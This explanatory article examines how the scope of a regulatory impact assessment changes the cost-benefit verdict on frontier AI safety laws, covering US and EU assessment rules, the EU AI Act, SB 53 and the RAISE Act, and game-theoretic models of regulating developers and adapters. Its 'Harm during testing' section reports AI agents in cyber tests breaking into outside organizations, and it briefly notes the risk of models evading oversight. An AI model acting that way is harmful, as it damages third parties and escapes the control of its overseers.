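# How system boundaries shape cost-benefit assessments of frontier AI safety rules

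## What is a regulatory impact assessment, and what is its system boundary?

A regulatory impact assessment is a document, usually official, that sets out the expected effects of a proposed rule and its alternatives, including doing nothing. Governments write them for rules on air pollution, vehicles, workplaces and much else, and now for some rules on artificial intelligence. Most contain a cost-benefit analysis, which expresses a rule's gains and losses in money where possible and compares the totals. The assessment can also describe effects that nobody knows how to price, and show which groups gain and which lose.

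Every assessment has a system boundary, the line between what it counts and what it leaves out, because no analyst can follow every consequence of a rule. This boundary is hard to draw for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One model can serve thousands of unrelated purposes in dozens of countries, and its developer may run it internally for months before anyone outside sees it. The choice of boundary can change whether a safety rule's benefits appear to exceed its costs.

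### Who has to write one

In the United States, presidential orders impose this duty on federal agencies. Ronald Reagan issued the first strict version in 1981. The framework in use today is Bill Clinton's *Executive Order 12866, Regulatory Planning and Review* (1993). It directs agencies to assess the costs and benefits of each available alternative and to choose the one with the largest net benefits, unless a statute requires something else. An agency may adopt a rule only on "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". The word "justify" softened Reagan's numerical test and left room for effects that are not expressed in money.

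The analysis an agency must do depends on the size of the rule. According to the Center for Effective Government, the agency must send an assessment of costs and benefits for every significant rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations. Economically significant rules, usually those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, need a fuller analysis. That definition still appeared in OIRA's 2026 list of rules under review. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, counted 345 rules above that threshold in the federal pipeline in *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026), compared with 243 in the spring 2025 agenda. The institute attributes the rise to deregulation, since an agency that repeals a large rule often has to go through the same process.

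The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives instructions for the analysis itself in a guidance document called Circular A-4. OMB (2023) replaced the circular's 2003 version with one that, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, recommended a global point of view and a default rate of 2 percent for discounting the future. Less than fifteen months later, the new president, Donald Trump, ordered OMB in *Executive Order 14192, Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) to revoke the new circular and bring back the old one, which changed the official advice on two boundaries, namely which people to count and how much weight to give future years.

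Trump's order also added a second test. An agency that proposes a new regulation must name at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the order required the net cost of all regulations finalized in fiscal year 2025 to be "significantly less than zero". This budget counts only costs, not benefits, so a rule can easily pass a cost-benefit analysis and still exceed its agency's allowance.

The European Union started later, and its requirement covers more. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, introduced impact assessment in 2002, and *Impact assessment in EU lawmaking* describes it as a requirement for all major proposals. The European Commission (2015), in its draft of an agreement with the two bodies that pass EU laws, the Parliament and the Council, set the threshold at "significant economic, environmental or social impacts". The three institutions concluded the agreement in 2016,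 and the Parliament's research service still judged assessments against it in *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments* (2025). According to the Commission's *Impact assessments* page, each report must describe the environmental, social and economic impacts and who will be affected. An independent Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the report's quality, and the report then goes to the Parliament and the Council with the proposal.

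The Commission assesses proposed laws, while American agencies are required to do assessments only when they write regulations under a law that has already passed. This difference largely explains why there is little evidence on frontier AI.

### The sum, and where each boundary enters it

A cost-benefit analysis comes down to one line:

Net benefit = Σₜ Σᵢ (Bᵢₜ − Cᵢₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Bᵢₜ is the harm that the rule spares person i in year t, and Cᵢₜ is what the rule costs that person in that year, both in money. The analyst subtracts Cᵢₜ from Bᵢₜ, discounts the result if it lies in the future, and adds up the results for all the people and years that count.

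B and C are both differences from a baseline, the world without the rule. In its guidelines for economic analysis, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines this baseline as the best assessment of how the world would evolve absent the regulation. A common mistake is to compare the world after the rule with the world before it, even though AI and its developers would have changed in the meantime anyway. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the major developers already carry out many of the measures these laws require. Whatever they would do without the rule belongs in the baseline, so the assessment should not count its expense as a cost of the rule or the harm it prevents as a benefit.

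The EPA's guidelines also include in the baseline any regulation that is certain to take effect by other means, such as state action. The baseline for a federal frontier AI law today would therefore include the frontier AI laws that several states already have. When analysts cannot settle on one plausible baseline, the guidelines allow more than one. The EPA did this in 2019, when it repealed a definition of the waters under federal protection and could not tell which states would keep the old standard on their own.

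The sum over i includes everyone with standing, meaning the people whose gains and losses count. The broadest definition of this group is, in the EPA's words, "all persons who may be affected", wherever and whenever they live. Analysts usually draw a narrower boundary, counting costs to the regulated firms, whoever owns them, and benefits to the country's own residents. Under the guidelines, if a group's costs count, its benefits must count too.

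The sum over t stops at the time horizon, the last year whose effects count. To compare future gains and losses with present ones, the analyst reduces them by a yearly percentage, the discount rate r. At 2 percent, a harm of $100 million ten years away counts as $82 million now.

The other boundaries are within B and C, where they are easier to miss. To estimate B, an analyst must list which kinds of harm count and which models and stages of use (testing, internal use, public release) to examine for them. Estimating C requires the same list of models and stages, plus a list of costs. That list will include compliance staff but may omit the value that users lose while they wait for a delayed model.

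Suppose a rule requires developers to test their models before release. They spend $60 million on tests this year, $20 million of which they would have spent anyway, and users lose $30 million because useful models arrive later. The rule prevents $100 million of harm ten years from now. If we count all of these effects and use a 2 percent discount rate, the benefits are worth $82 million and the costs are $70 million. Each row below changes one thing, and keeps the rest the same, to show its effect.

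| What the analyst changes | Net benefit, $ million |
|---|---|
| Nothing: everything counts | +12 |
| Baseline: charges the rule for tests that developers would run anyway | −8 |
| Models and stages: leaves out internal use, the source of 30% of the prevented harm | −13 |
| Costs: leaves out what users lose through delay | +42 |
| Harms: leaves out fraud, 40% of the prevented harm | −21 |
| People: leaves out foreigners, who would have suffered half of the harm | −29 |
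| Years: stops after year five | −70 |

These figures were chosen to make costs and benefits nearly equal, so almost any change of boundary changes the result. If the prevented harm were ten times larger, the rule would pass in every row except the last, where the short horizon excludes the whole benefit. How often real rules resemble the first case or the second is an empirical question.

Even when the boundary is wide, adding up gains and losses across people can cause problems. A rule passes the underlying test if those who gain could in principle compensate those who lose, even if nobody pays the compensation. Money that only changes hands therefore cancels out. For example, a fine that a developer pays to the state is a loss to the developer and an equal gain to the state. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes Greg Leiserson and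 Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who object that for tax and benefit programs the method ignores the goals behind the rules. This objection applies less to a frontier safety rule, which aims mainly to prevent harm, though it would apply to any part of such a rule that deliberately transfers money.

Adding up costs and benefits also requires money values for them. Under the EPA's guidelines, analysts should quantify the largest effects first, describe the rest in words, and put equal effort into costs and benefits. Practice can depart from these guidelines. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting money values on the health benefits of certain air rules, on the ground that the old figures suggested more certainty than the science allowed. The agency still estimates the cuts in emissions, but its dollar figures for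 those rules now include costs and no health benefits. The same could easily happen with a frontier AI rule, because a developer can estimate the cost of its compliance staff far more confidently than anyone can estimate the cost of a cyberattack that did not happen.

### Why the risks of AI appear as benefits

In an assessment of a safety rule, the risks of AI appear under benefits and the benefits of AI appear under costs, which tends to confuse newcomers. The benefit of the rule is the harm it prevents, such as cyberattacks. The cost is what it takes to comply, plus any benefits of AI, such as faster research and cheaper software, that people lose or get later because of the rule.

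The EPA assesses pollution policies in the same way, calculating benefits as the damage in the baseline minus the damage with the policy in force. The assessment therefore counts only what a rule changes. A model may be worth billions to its users, but that value adds nothing to the costs of a rule that neither delays nor restricts it. Likewise, the harm from a catastrophe adds nothing to a rule's benefits unless the rule would make the catastrophe less likely. Much public argument about AI regulation mistakenly weighs the technology's total promise against its total danger, when the assessment needs only the part of each that the rule would change.

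When a government repeals a safety rule, the costs and benefits switch places again, so companies' savings count as the benefit and the protection people lose counts as the cost.

### The rules to be assessed

Most frontier AI safety laws require similar things. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the EU's code of practice and a proposal from the developer Anthropic, and found four duties in all of them. The developer must write a safety framework, a document that explains how it will handle severe risks, and publish it, often with redactions. It must also assess the risks of each model, typically by running evaluations (structured tests for dangerous capabilities), and take measures against the risks it finds. Nearly all nine also require security against model theft, and many require reports to the authorities after serious incidents. Opinion is divided on audits,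 in which outsiders check the developer's work.

The four laws that matter most are the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. The EU AI Act places duties on makers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many distinct tasks. Makers of the most capable of these models, which the act treats as carrying "systemic risk", have heavier duties of evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The three state laws cover much of the same ground, though each sets its own criteria for which models it covers.

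| Law | Status | Time limit for incident reports | Outside evaluation or audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Law since 2024 | 2 to 15 days by severity, under the code of practice | Optional in the act; the code requires it, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Governor signed it in September 2025; the state is putting it into practice | 15 days; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Optional; developers disclose whether they use one |
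| New York RAISE Act | Governor signed it in December 2025; amendments followed | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Optional; developers disclose whether they use one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Approved by June 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | Mandatory |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 a year after its passage, credits the California law with inspiring the other two states. It describes the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The benefit of this approach is hard to estimate because, unlike a limit on emissions, which removes a known quantity of a pollutant, a duty to publish and report can prevent harm only through what developers, officials and the public do with the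 information.

### Why full assessments are rare

The American laws in the table are all state statutes. Executive Order 12866 binds only federal agencies, so it did not require the legislatures of California, New York or Illinois to seek a full cost-benefit analysis before voting (nor does it bind Congress). Many states run their own assessment programs, which vary in depth, and an agency that later writes regulations under one of these laws may have to produce some form of assessment.

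The US federal government has mostly avoided binding rules. In spring 2026, the White House considered making developers submit their most capable models for government review before release. CSIS reports that the order issued in June set up a voluntary scheme instead, and a federal testing center signed evaluation agreements with several developers. Executive Order 12866 applies to general statements that an agency intends to have the force of law. Agreements that companies are free to decline do not appear to meet that definition, so they would probably not require an impact assessment. Executive Order 12866 also exempts most rules that concern a military or foreign affairs function, which could include some future AI rules written on national security grounds.

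The EU assesses bills as the Commission proposes them. The Commission published its AI Act proposal in 2021, before ChatGPT, and in 2023 lawmakers hurried to change the text to deal with generative models. No rule required them to assess the new duties first. Under the agreement between the EU institutions, as the European Parliament summarizes it, impact assessments must not impair lawmakers' ability to propose amendments. The Parliament and the Council can assess their own changes, and *Impact assessment in EU lawmaking* describes a growing use of assessment throughout the legislative process, but the final law can still differ from the proposal that was assessed. The AI Act differed greatly from its proposal, and even the final text states the frontier duties in broad terms and leaves the detail to the code of practice. An analyst who read the whole law in 2024 could not have learned from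 it what an evaluation would involve or cost.

State bills changed just as much. The drafters of SB 53 added mandatory outside evaluation in July 2025 and dropped it before the final text. New York's bill also started with an outside evaluation requirement that was later dropped. A cost estimate made while either bill contained this requirement would have included one of the bill's most contested provisions, which did not become law.

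The remaining obstacle is a lack of evidence. Singer and colleagues describe policymakers as caught between acting too early, which may lock in bad policy, and waiting too long. SB 53 is partly a response to this dilemma, since it is meant to generate information about AI risks for later policies. An assessment written before the law passed would have needed some of the information it was designed to collect. For now, assessments of broader AI laws have to serve as substitutes. They can show how analysts draw boundaries around AI, but they don't contain the missing figures for a frontier safety rule.

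## Which AI models and which stages of use are assessed?

A safety rule for frontier AI can apply to a model, a product built on the model, a use of that product, or the whole company that made the model. An analyst assessing the rule must also choose which of these to examine for costs and prevented harm. That choice can differ from the rule's scope, since some of both may occur at firms that have no duties under the rule.

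Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, a software company builds a medical assistant on it, and a hospital uses the assistant to decide which patients a doctor should see first.

| Object of the assessment | What it brings in | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Dangerous abilities that it carries into every product | The software company's additions; theft of the developer's research secrets |
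| The product | The software company's tests; faulty medical advice | Other products built on the same model; the developer's internal use |
| The use | Harm to the hospital's patients; the hospital's paperwork | Harm that occurs before anyone uses the product; uses that nobody foresaw |
| The developer | Training, security, staff vetting and internal use, for all its models | The software company and the hospital; developers too small for the rule |

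### The case for looking at the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. It mainly criticizes the usual way of selecting models, by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models above 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which performs better the longer it reasons about a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used too little compute for the bill to cover it.

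Training compute is also hard to measure. Developers often restart failed training runs, and they use existing models to write training data for new ones, so lawmakers have to decide whether to count that compute. If a covered model produces a better design, they also have to decide whether the law covers the next model, which uses that design and takes less compute to train. Two states could decide these questions differently and regulate different models under laws that look the same.

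Some risks do not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that poorly secures a powerful algorithm and loses it to a foreign government. In another example, a developer owns a highly capable model without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with it. The two could be very dangerous together, but neither is alone, so an analyst who examined them one at a time would find little harm to prevent.

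Regulating uses has different problems. A hospital can't detect a tendency to deceive that a model picked up in training, and lawmakers can't list uses that nobody has invented yet. The costs can also affect many people. Texas' HB 1709, a 2025 bill, addressed AI in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. By Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

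They offer sample wording for a law that would instead cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They argue that spending by the leading companies changes more slowly than their models do, and that legislators without technical training can follow it. American law already regulates many banks and insurers in this way.

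Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that a developer could split itself into several companies, each below the limit. They reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, whose makers spend far less than $1 billion. They believe the largest developers would still need special rules in that case, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. Spending is also an even less direct measure of danger than compute, since a company can spend heavily on mediocre models.

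The argument works better as advice on where to look than on whom to regulate. An analyst who starts with the developer will see its security, its internal use of models and the interactions between them, and can still follow a model to the software company and the hospital. But the business-as-usual share is harder to separate out, because the same security team protects every model the developer owns and would protect most of them without the rule.

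### What the EU assessed in 2021

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal for the AI Act, covered AI systems, meaning software, alone or inside a machine, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The Commission classified these systems by intended use, so a program for ranking job applicants would face strict requirements, while one for sorting holiday photographs would not.

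The Commission compared five options, ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI application regardless of risk. It preferred mandatory requirements for high-risk uses and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. None of the options would have imposed duties specifically on makers of general-purpose models. The Commission called AI a general-purpose technology, but it meant the whole family of programming techniques, much as economists use the phrase for electricity.

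To illustrate safety risks, the Commission used products such as a medical scanner that misdiagnoses patients who differ from those in its training data, a self-driving car that mishandles an unusual road, and an industrial robot that works fast and hurts someone. Its examples of malicious attacks are attacks on AI systems, such as stickers that make a car misread a stop sign, whereas people who worry about frontier AI worry at least as much about attacks carried out with it. In a footnote, the Commission added that most AI systems at the time still followed rules written by programmers.

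The Commission also explicitly excluded AI for solely military purposes, though it included products with both military and civilian uses. It left out changes to liability law and to safety laws for particular sectors, which it was preparing separately. The stated scope covered the development and use of AI systems, but the safety problems the Commission described mostly appear once a system is in use. The Commission gave some attention to what happens after a sale, because existing safety checks are designed for products that stay the same, whereas some AI systems change considerably.

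This was a reasonable thing to assess for the rule the Commission proposed, but it makes the results hard to reuse for frontier rules. The Commission's compliance-cost figures describe the makers of high-risk systems, of which there could be thousands, while a frontier rule covers a handful of developers with much larger budgets and different duties. Multiplying the old cost per system by the number of frontier models would give a precise figure that doesn't measure the cost of a frontier rule.

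### The duties that came later

General-purpose AI entered the bill while governments and the Parliament were amending it. In September 2022, ten industry associations urged the EU institutions to leave it out, in a statement led by the software trade association BSA (2022). They said that including it would overturn the act's risk-based approach and put "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI". They also predicted damage to open-source development and to the adoption of AI in Europe. The associations were interested parties writing two months before ChatGPT's release, when it was easier to call such models low-risk. But they were right that the change affected the proposal's basic approach, which was to judge AI by its use.

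In a statement on the governments' draft, BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organizations, pointed out that the Commission's text had not included general-purpose AI and called an impact assessment crucial. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, seemed to agree. According to Futurium's *Council of EU*, the Council's position was that certain high-risk requirements would extend to general-purpose systems only after a follow-up act had specified how, "based on a consultation and detailed impact assessment".

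Negotiators dropped that plan. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament confirmed its own on 14 June 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement*. The Parliament wanted the law itself to set requirements for foundation models, its term for the large models underneath many products. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a note to governments dated 28 November, merged the two approaches a week before the decisive talks. Under this draft, every maker of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate and document it, and makers of models with systemic risk would have further duties. A code of practice would supply the detail. The final act kept this basic design. Its duties apply directly, so the follow-up act and its promised assessment were no longer needed.

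The Commission's 2021 assessment came before these duties and did not cover them. The evidence suggests that nobody assessed them later, though this is harder to establish. The Council of the EU described the provisions to governments as containing "only very limited obligations" and asked them to accept the compromise, without citing any estimate of its costs or benefits. One day earlier, six industry associations had complained in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) that such late additions "would not be grounded in any impact assessment". Their sentence follows a passage on copyright, so it may refer only to the new copyright duties. If an unpublished study exists within the institutions, nobody cited it when it would have been most useful, and it probably had little influence on the law.

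### How a threshold sets the number of firms

To estimate a law's total cost, an analyst multiplies the cost per firm by the number of firms covered, which depends on the law's threshold. Under the EU act, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The November 2023 draft set the threshold at 10²⁶ and included a separate test, which a model met once it had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Within months, lawmakers lowered the compute threshold tenfold and made the user count one of several criteria for designation, so an assessment of the draft would have counted too few firms for the final law.

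California's SB 53 has two tiers. A developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish information when it releases the model and report serious safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described such a mixture of a model-based threshold and company-wide duties as a possible intermediate step. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a test based on how much a developer had spent on compute, but later amendments replaced that test with California's revenue figure.

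The five firms below are imaginary. Each offers its models in both the EU and California.

| Firm (largest training run; yearly revenue; yearly AI research spending) | EU act, systemic-risk duties | SB 53, any duties | SB 53, full duties | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader (5 × 10²⁶; $20 billion; $10 billion) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Young laboratory (2 × 10²⁶; $100 million; $1.5 billion) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
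| Technology group (4 × 10²⁵; $80 billion; $3 billion) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Small laboratory (3 × 10²⁵; $150 million; $300 million) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Adapter of another firm's model (10²³; $2 billion; $50 million) | No | No | No | No |
| **Firms counted** | **4** | **2** | **1** | **3** |

If full compliance cost each firm $10 million a year, the same industry would pay $40 million under the EU's threshold and $10 million under California's upper tier. The benefits would also be smaller under California's tier, since a rule prevents little harm at firms it does not cover. The young laboratory matters most here, because its training run is well above both compute thresholds and its low revenue does not indicate how dangerous its model is. The number of firms covered affects the cost of Illinois' SB 315 even more, because every firm with the full set of duties must also pay for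 an outside audit.

The count will also change over the years an assessment covers. Training runs grow and computing gets cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold covers more developers each year, including some that have fallen far behind the frontier. SB 1047's drafters tried to prevent this by also requiring that training cost at least $100 million in compute. The EU's capability test avoids the problem in principle, because it compares each model with the best ones available. But a capability test relies on somebody finding the capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties bring a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for them.

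### From training to open weights

The developer of a frontier model trains it, tests it, and often uses it inside the company, for instance to write software or help with research. Public release may follow months later. Other companies then adapt the model, and some developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run or change a copy.

SB 53 covers a developer once it starts a large enough training run. A large developer's safety framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and publish a report on the model at release. A firm that adapts someone else's model has no duties under SB 53 unless its own training passes the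 threshold. The New York and Illinois laws have similar core duties. As a result, much of the compliance cost in all three states arises before a model is sold or from uses that involve no sale.

It is harder to tell which stages the EU act covers. Some critics argue that it doesn't cover much of the testing done before release, and parts of the text support them. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The November 2023 draft already contained an exclusion of this kind.

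Other provisions of the EU AI Act suggest that its duties can begin before a model is released. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen before training ends. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The final text is broader than the 2023 draft, which mentioned only placing the model on the market, putting it into service, and use. The act's introductory text says that purely internal use normally falls outside the definition, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

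The critics are therefore mostly wrong about a model that its developer later sells in the EU, because the developer must have examined it before release. They have a better case about a model that the developer keeps for itself, because the act's text can be read as either covering or excluding it. An analyst could reasonably calculate the act's effects both with and without such models.

The EU act covers more of what happens to a model after release than SB 53 does. A company that substantially changes a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new version. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that this happens when the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. Few companies that modify a model will use that much, so most stay outside the frontier duties, though a product with a high-risk use has its own duties. Developers that publish their weights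 under an open-source license are exempt from some of the act's documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Open-weight models are particularly hard to assess because nobody can recall the copies after release. A duty that applies only up to release has to prevent in advance all the harm that later versions might do, including versions with the safeguards removed. An analyst who stops at release will miss that harm, while one who follows the model further must estimate how much of it the developer could have prevented and how much would have happened anyway with another freely available model.

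### Harm during testing

An assessment that covers only released products would leave out harm that models did during testing in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) lists an internal model among those involved.

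All of this harm came from tests rather than from customers using a product, so an analyst who starts at release would record it as zero, even where the model was already on sale. Existing laws might not cover such events either. Most of the incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in without any of these might go unreported. The EU's exception for testing in real-world conditions was written for planned trials outside the laboratory, so it fits badly with a test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment but did not.

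Including the testing stage affects both the benefits and the costs of a rule. The benefits of a rule that makes developers isolate their tests properly would include preventing some of these break-ins. But most frontier safety rules also require more testing, and each additional test of a dangerous skill could cause harm. The expected damage from tests that developers run only because of a rule belongs among its costs.

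The incidents are good evidence that the stage belongs inside the boundary, but they are too few to show how often such accidents happen or what they cost on average. The real share of harm from internal use could be much higher or lower than the 30 percent in the invented example above.

### How counting one firm can give the wrong sign

Leaving a firm out of an assessment can make a harmful rule look beneficial, which is a worse error than the underestimate that usually comes from leaving out a stage. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can happen, using a mathematical model of two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and an adapter turns it into a product. Either company can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

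The regulator moves first and may set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the adapter or both. The companies agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then brings safety up to some level a, knowing how the adapter will respond, and the adapter raises it further to b. Buyers pay more for a safer product. In the simplest version, revenue equals b, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With an even split, the profits are:

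Developer: b/2 − a²

Adapter: b/2 − (b − a)²

Without a rule, the adapter earns the most by adding 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives. The developer can foresee this, and its own best choice is also 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.50.

Now suppose the regulator requires the adapter's product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and requires nothing of the developer. Although the product is already safer than that, the requirement means the developer no longer has to contribute anything. If the developer adds no safety, the law forces the adapter to provide all the required safety itself. The adapter will do so as long as it doesn't lose money, and here it still makes a tiny profit.

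| | No rule | Adapter must reach 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0 |
| Safety added by the adapter | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| **Safety of the product** | **0.50** | **0.49** |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.2450 |
| Adapter's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 |

The product becomes less safe because the developer stops contributing. An analyst who looks only at the adapter, the only company with a duty, will still record a benefit, because the safety the adapter adds almost doubles. The loss in this example is small, but it can be larger. With an even split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 removes almost a quarter of it. A minimum above 0.50 does not lower safety, since the adapter must then deliver more than the market did without the rule. This is why Laufer and colleagues limit their warning to weak rules.

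In their own worked example, the companies bargain over the revenue split knowing the rule. The developer ends up with almost 88 percent of the revenue, the adapter makes no profit, and safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49. They prove that in this type of model some weak rule on the adapter will backfire however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The effect also appeared when they let the companies invest in performance as well as safety and solved nearly 50,000 versions of the game by computer.

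This result depends on assumptions that real markets may not meet. Buyers must notice safety and pay for it, because otherwise companies would not invest in it without a rule. Each gain in safety must cost more than the last. The developer must predict the adapter's behavior correctly, and everyone must obey the rule. The analysis treats safety as a single number, which implies that the adapter can make up for anything the developer left out. That is doubtful for a flaw that arose in training. The analysis further assumes that the adapter can't make the product less safe than the model it received, although people who adapt open-weight models sometimes do. The result proves that the sign can change, but doesn't show how often it does.

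Laufer and colleagues also find that regulation can remedy this in their model. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the adapter, safety doubles from its unregulated level and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without a rule. Both companies had wanted to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do the same. An analyst who counted only compliance spending would also miss this gain and report only a cost to both companies.

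The draft AI Act that the Commission assessed in 2021 placed its main duties on the makers of finished high-risk systems and none on the makers of general-purpose models as such. In Laufer and colleagues' economic model, this arrangement can backfire, but only if the requirements are weak, and the Commission's were fairly demanding. The final act puts duties on both groups. The Council of the EU said this change divides responsibility more fairly along the chain of companies, and on Laufer and colleagues' assumptions it may also have made the products safer. To test that, an assessment would have to include both groups and estimate how each responds to the other's duties.

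## Which costs of a safety rule are counted?

After choosing which firms and models to examine, an analyst has to decide which costs to count. Suppose a law makes a developer test every new model for dangerous skills and report the results. The most visible cost is paperwork: employees read the law, collect the results, fill in forms and answer officials' questions. The full cost of compliance also includes the engineers and computing time needed for the tests, and changes to any model that fails. If the tests take longer than the developer's other preparations, users have to wait for the model, and if the developer decides a market isn't worth the trouble, users there never get it. The rule can also affect the wider market. Investors may put their money elsewhere, small firms may stay out of the business, and customers may buy more AI because they trust it more.

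These layers can differ greatly in size. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite a 2014 US government report on the environmental impact statements that federal agencies must write before major projects. The average statement cost between $250,000 and $2 million but took 1,675 days (more than four and a half years). An analyst who counted only the cost of the document would miss whatever the public lost by waiting for the project. Consumers can also lose when products are withdrawn. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and reduced the benefit consumers got from the app market by about a third. A survey of compliance budgets would miss this loss because apps that no longer exist have no such budgets.

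The cost of a delay is also easy to exaggerate. Suppose a new model saves its users $40 million a month more than the models they already have. If a rule holds it back by a month, they lose $40 million rather than the model's full value, because they keep the old models and get the new one a month later. If every later model brings the same improvement and also arrives a month late, they lose another $40 million each time. They lose nothing from the rule if the developer would have spent that month testing anyway. Some economists weigh such losses against the chance of a catastrophe, but that requires looking much further ahead.

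### From 17 percent to €31 billion

One instructive dispute over costs concerns the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, whose main duties concerned high-risk systems. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated the costs on the Commission's behalf.

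One estimate is based on a hypothetical AI system worth €170,000. It includes the time a company would spend on each of five requirements, such as keeping records and arranging human oversight, which adds up to 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. It also includes €12,800 for a fifth of a full-time post, €5,000 for security tests and €500 for data. The total is €29,277, or 17 percent of the system's value, and covers both paperwork and much of the rest of compliance.

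The Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, used the 17 percent figure to claim that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, suggested that the Center had probably multiplied 17 percent by the highest forecast of all European AI investment from 2021 to 2025. It called this wrong because the main duties applied only to high-risk systems, which it took to be 10 percent of the total, and because companies would have met some of the requirements anyway.

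Adding up Renda and colleagues' yearly figures reproduces both sides' numbers:

| Total for the EU, 2021–2025 | High forecast, € billion | Low forecast, € billion |
|---|---|---|
| All AI investment | 182.0 | 78.9 |
| Compliance cost if every system is covered (17.2%) | 31.3 | 13.6 |
| The same, after deducting the business-as-usual share | 24.2 | 10.4 |
| The same, if only 10% of systems are covered | 2.4 | 1.0 |
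| The same, with the cost of certification added | 4.4 | No estimate |

Most of the gap comes from which AI systems are counted. Deducting business-as-usual costs removes less than a quarter of the total, while counting only high-risk systems removes nine tenths of what is left. CEPS was right on the larger point that €31 billion is roughly the cost of regulating every AI system regardless of risk, an option the Commission had considered and rejected.

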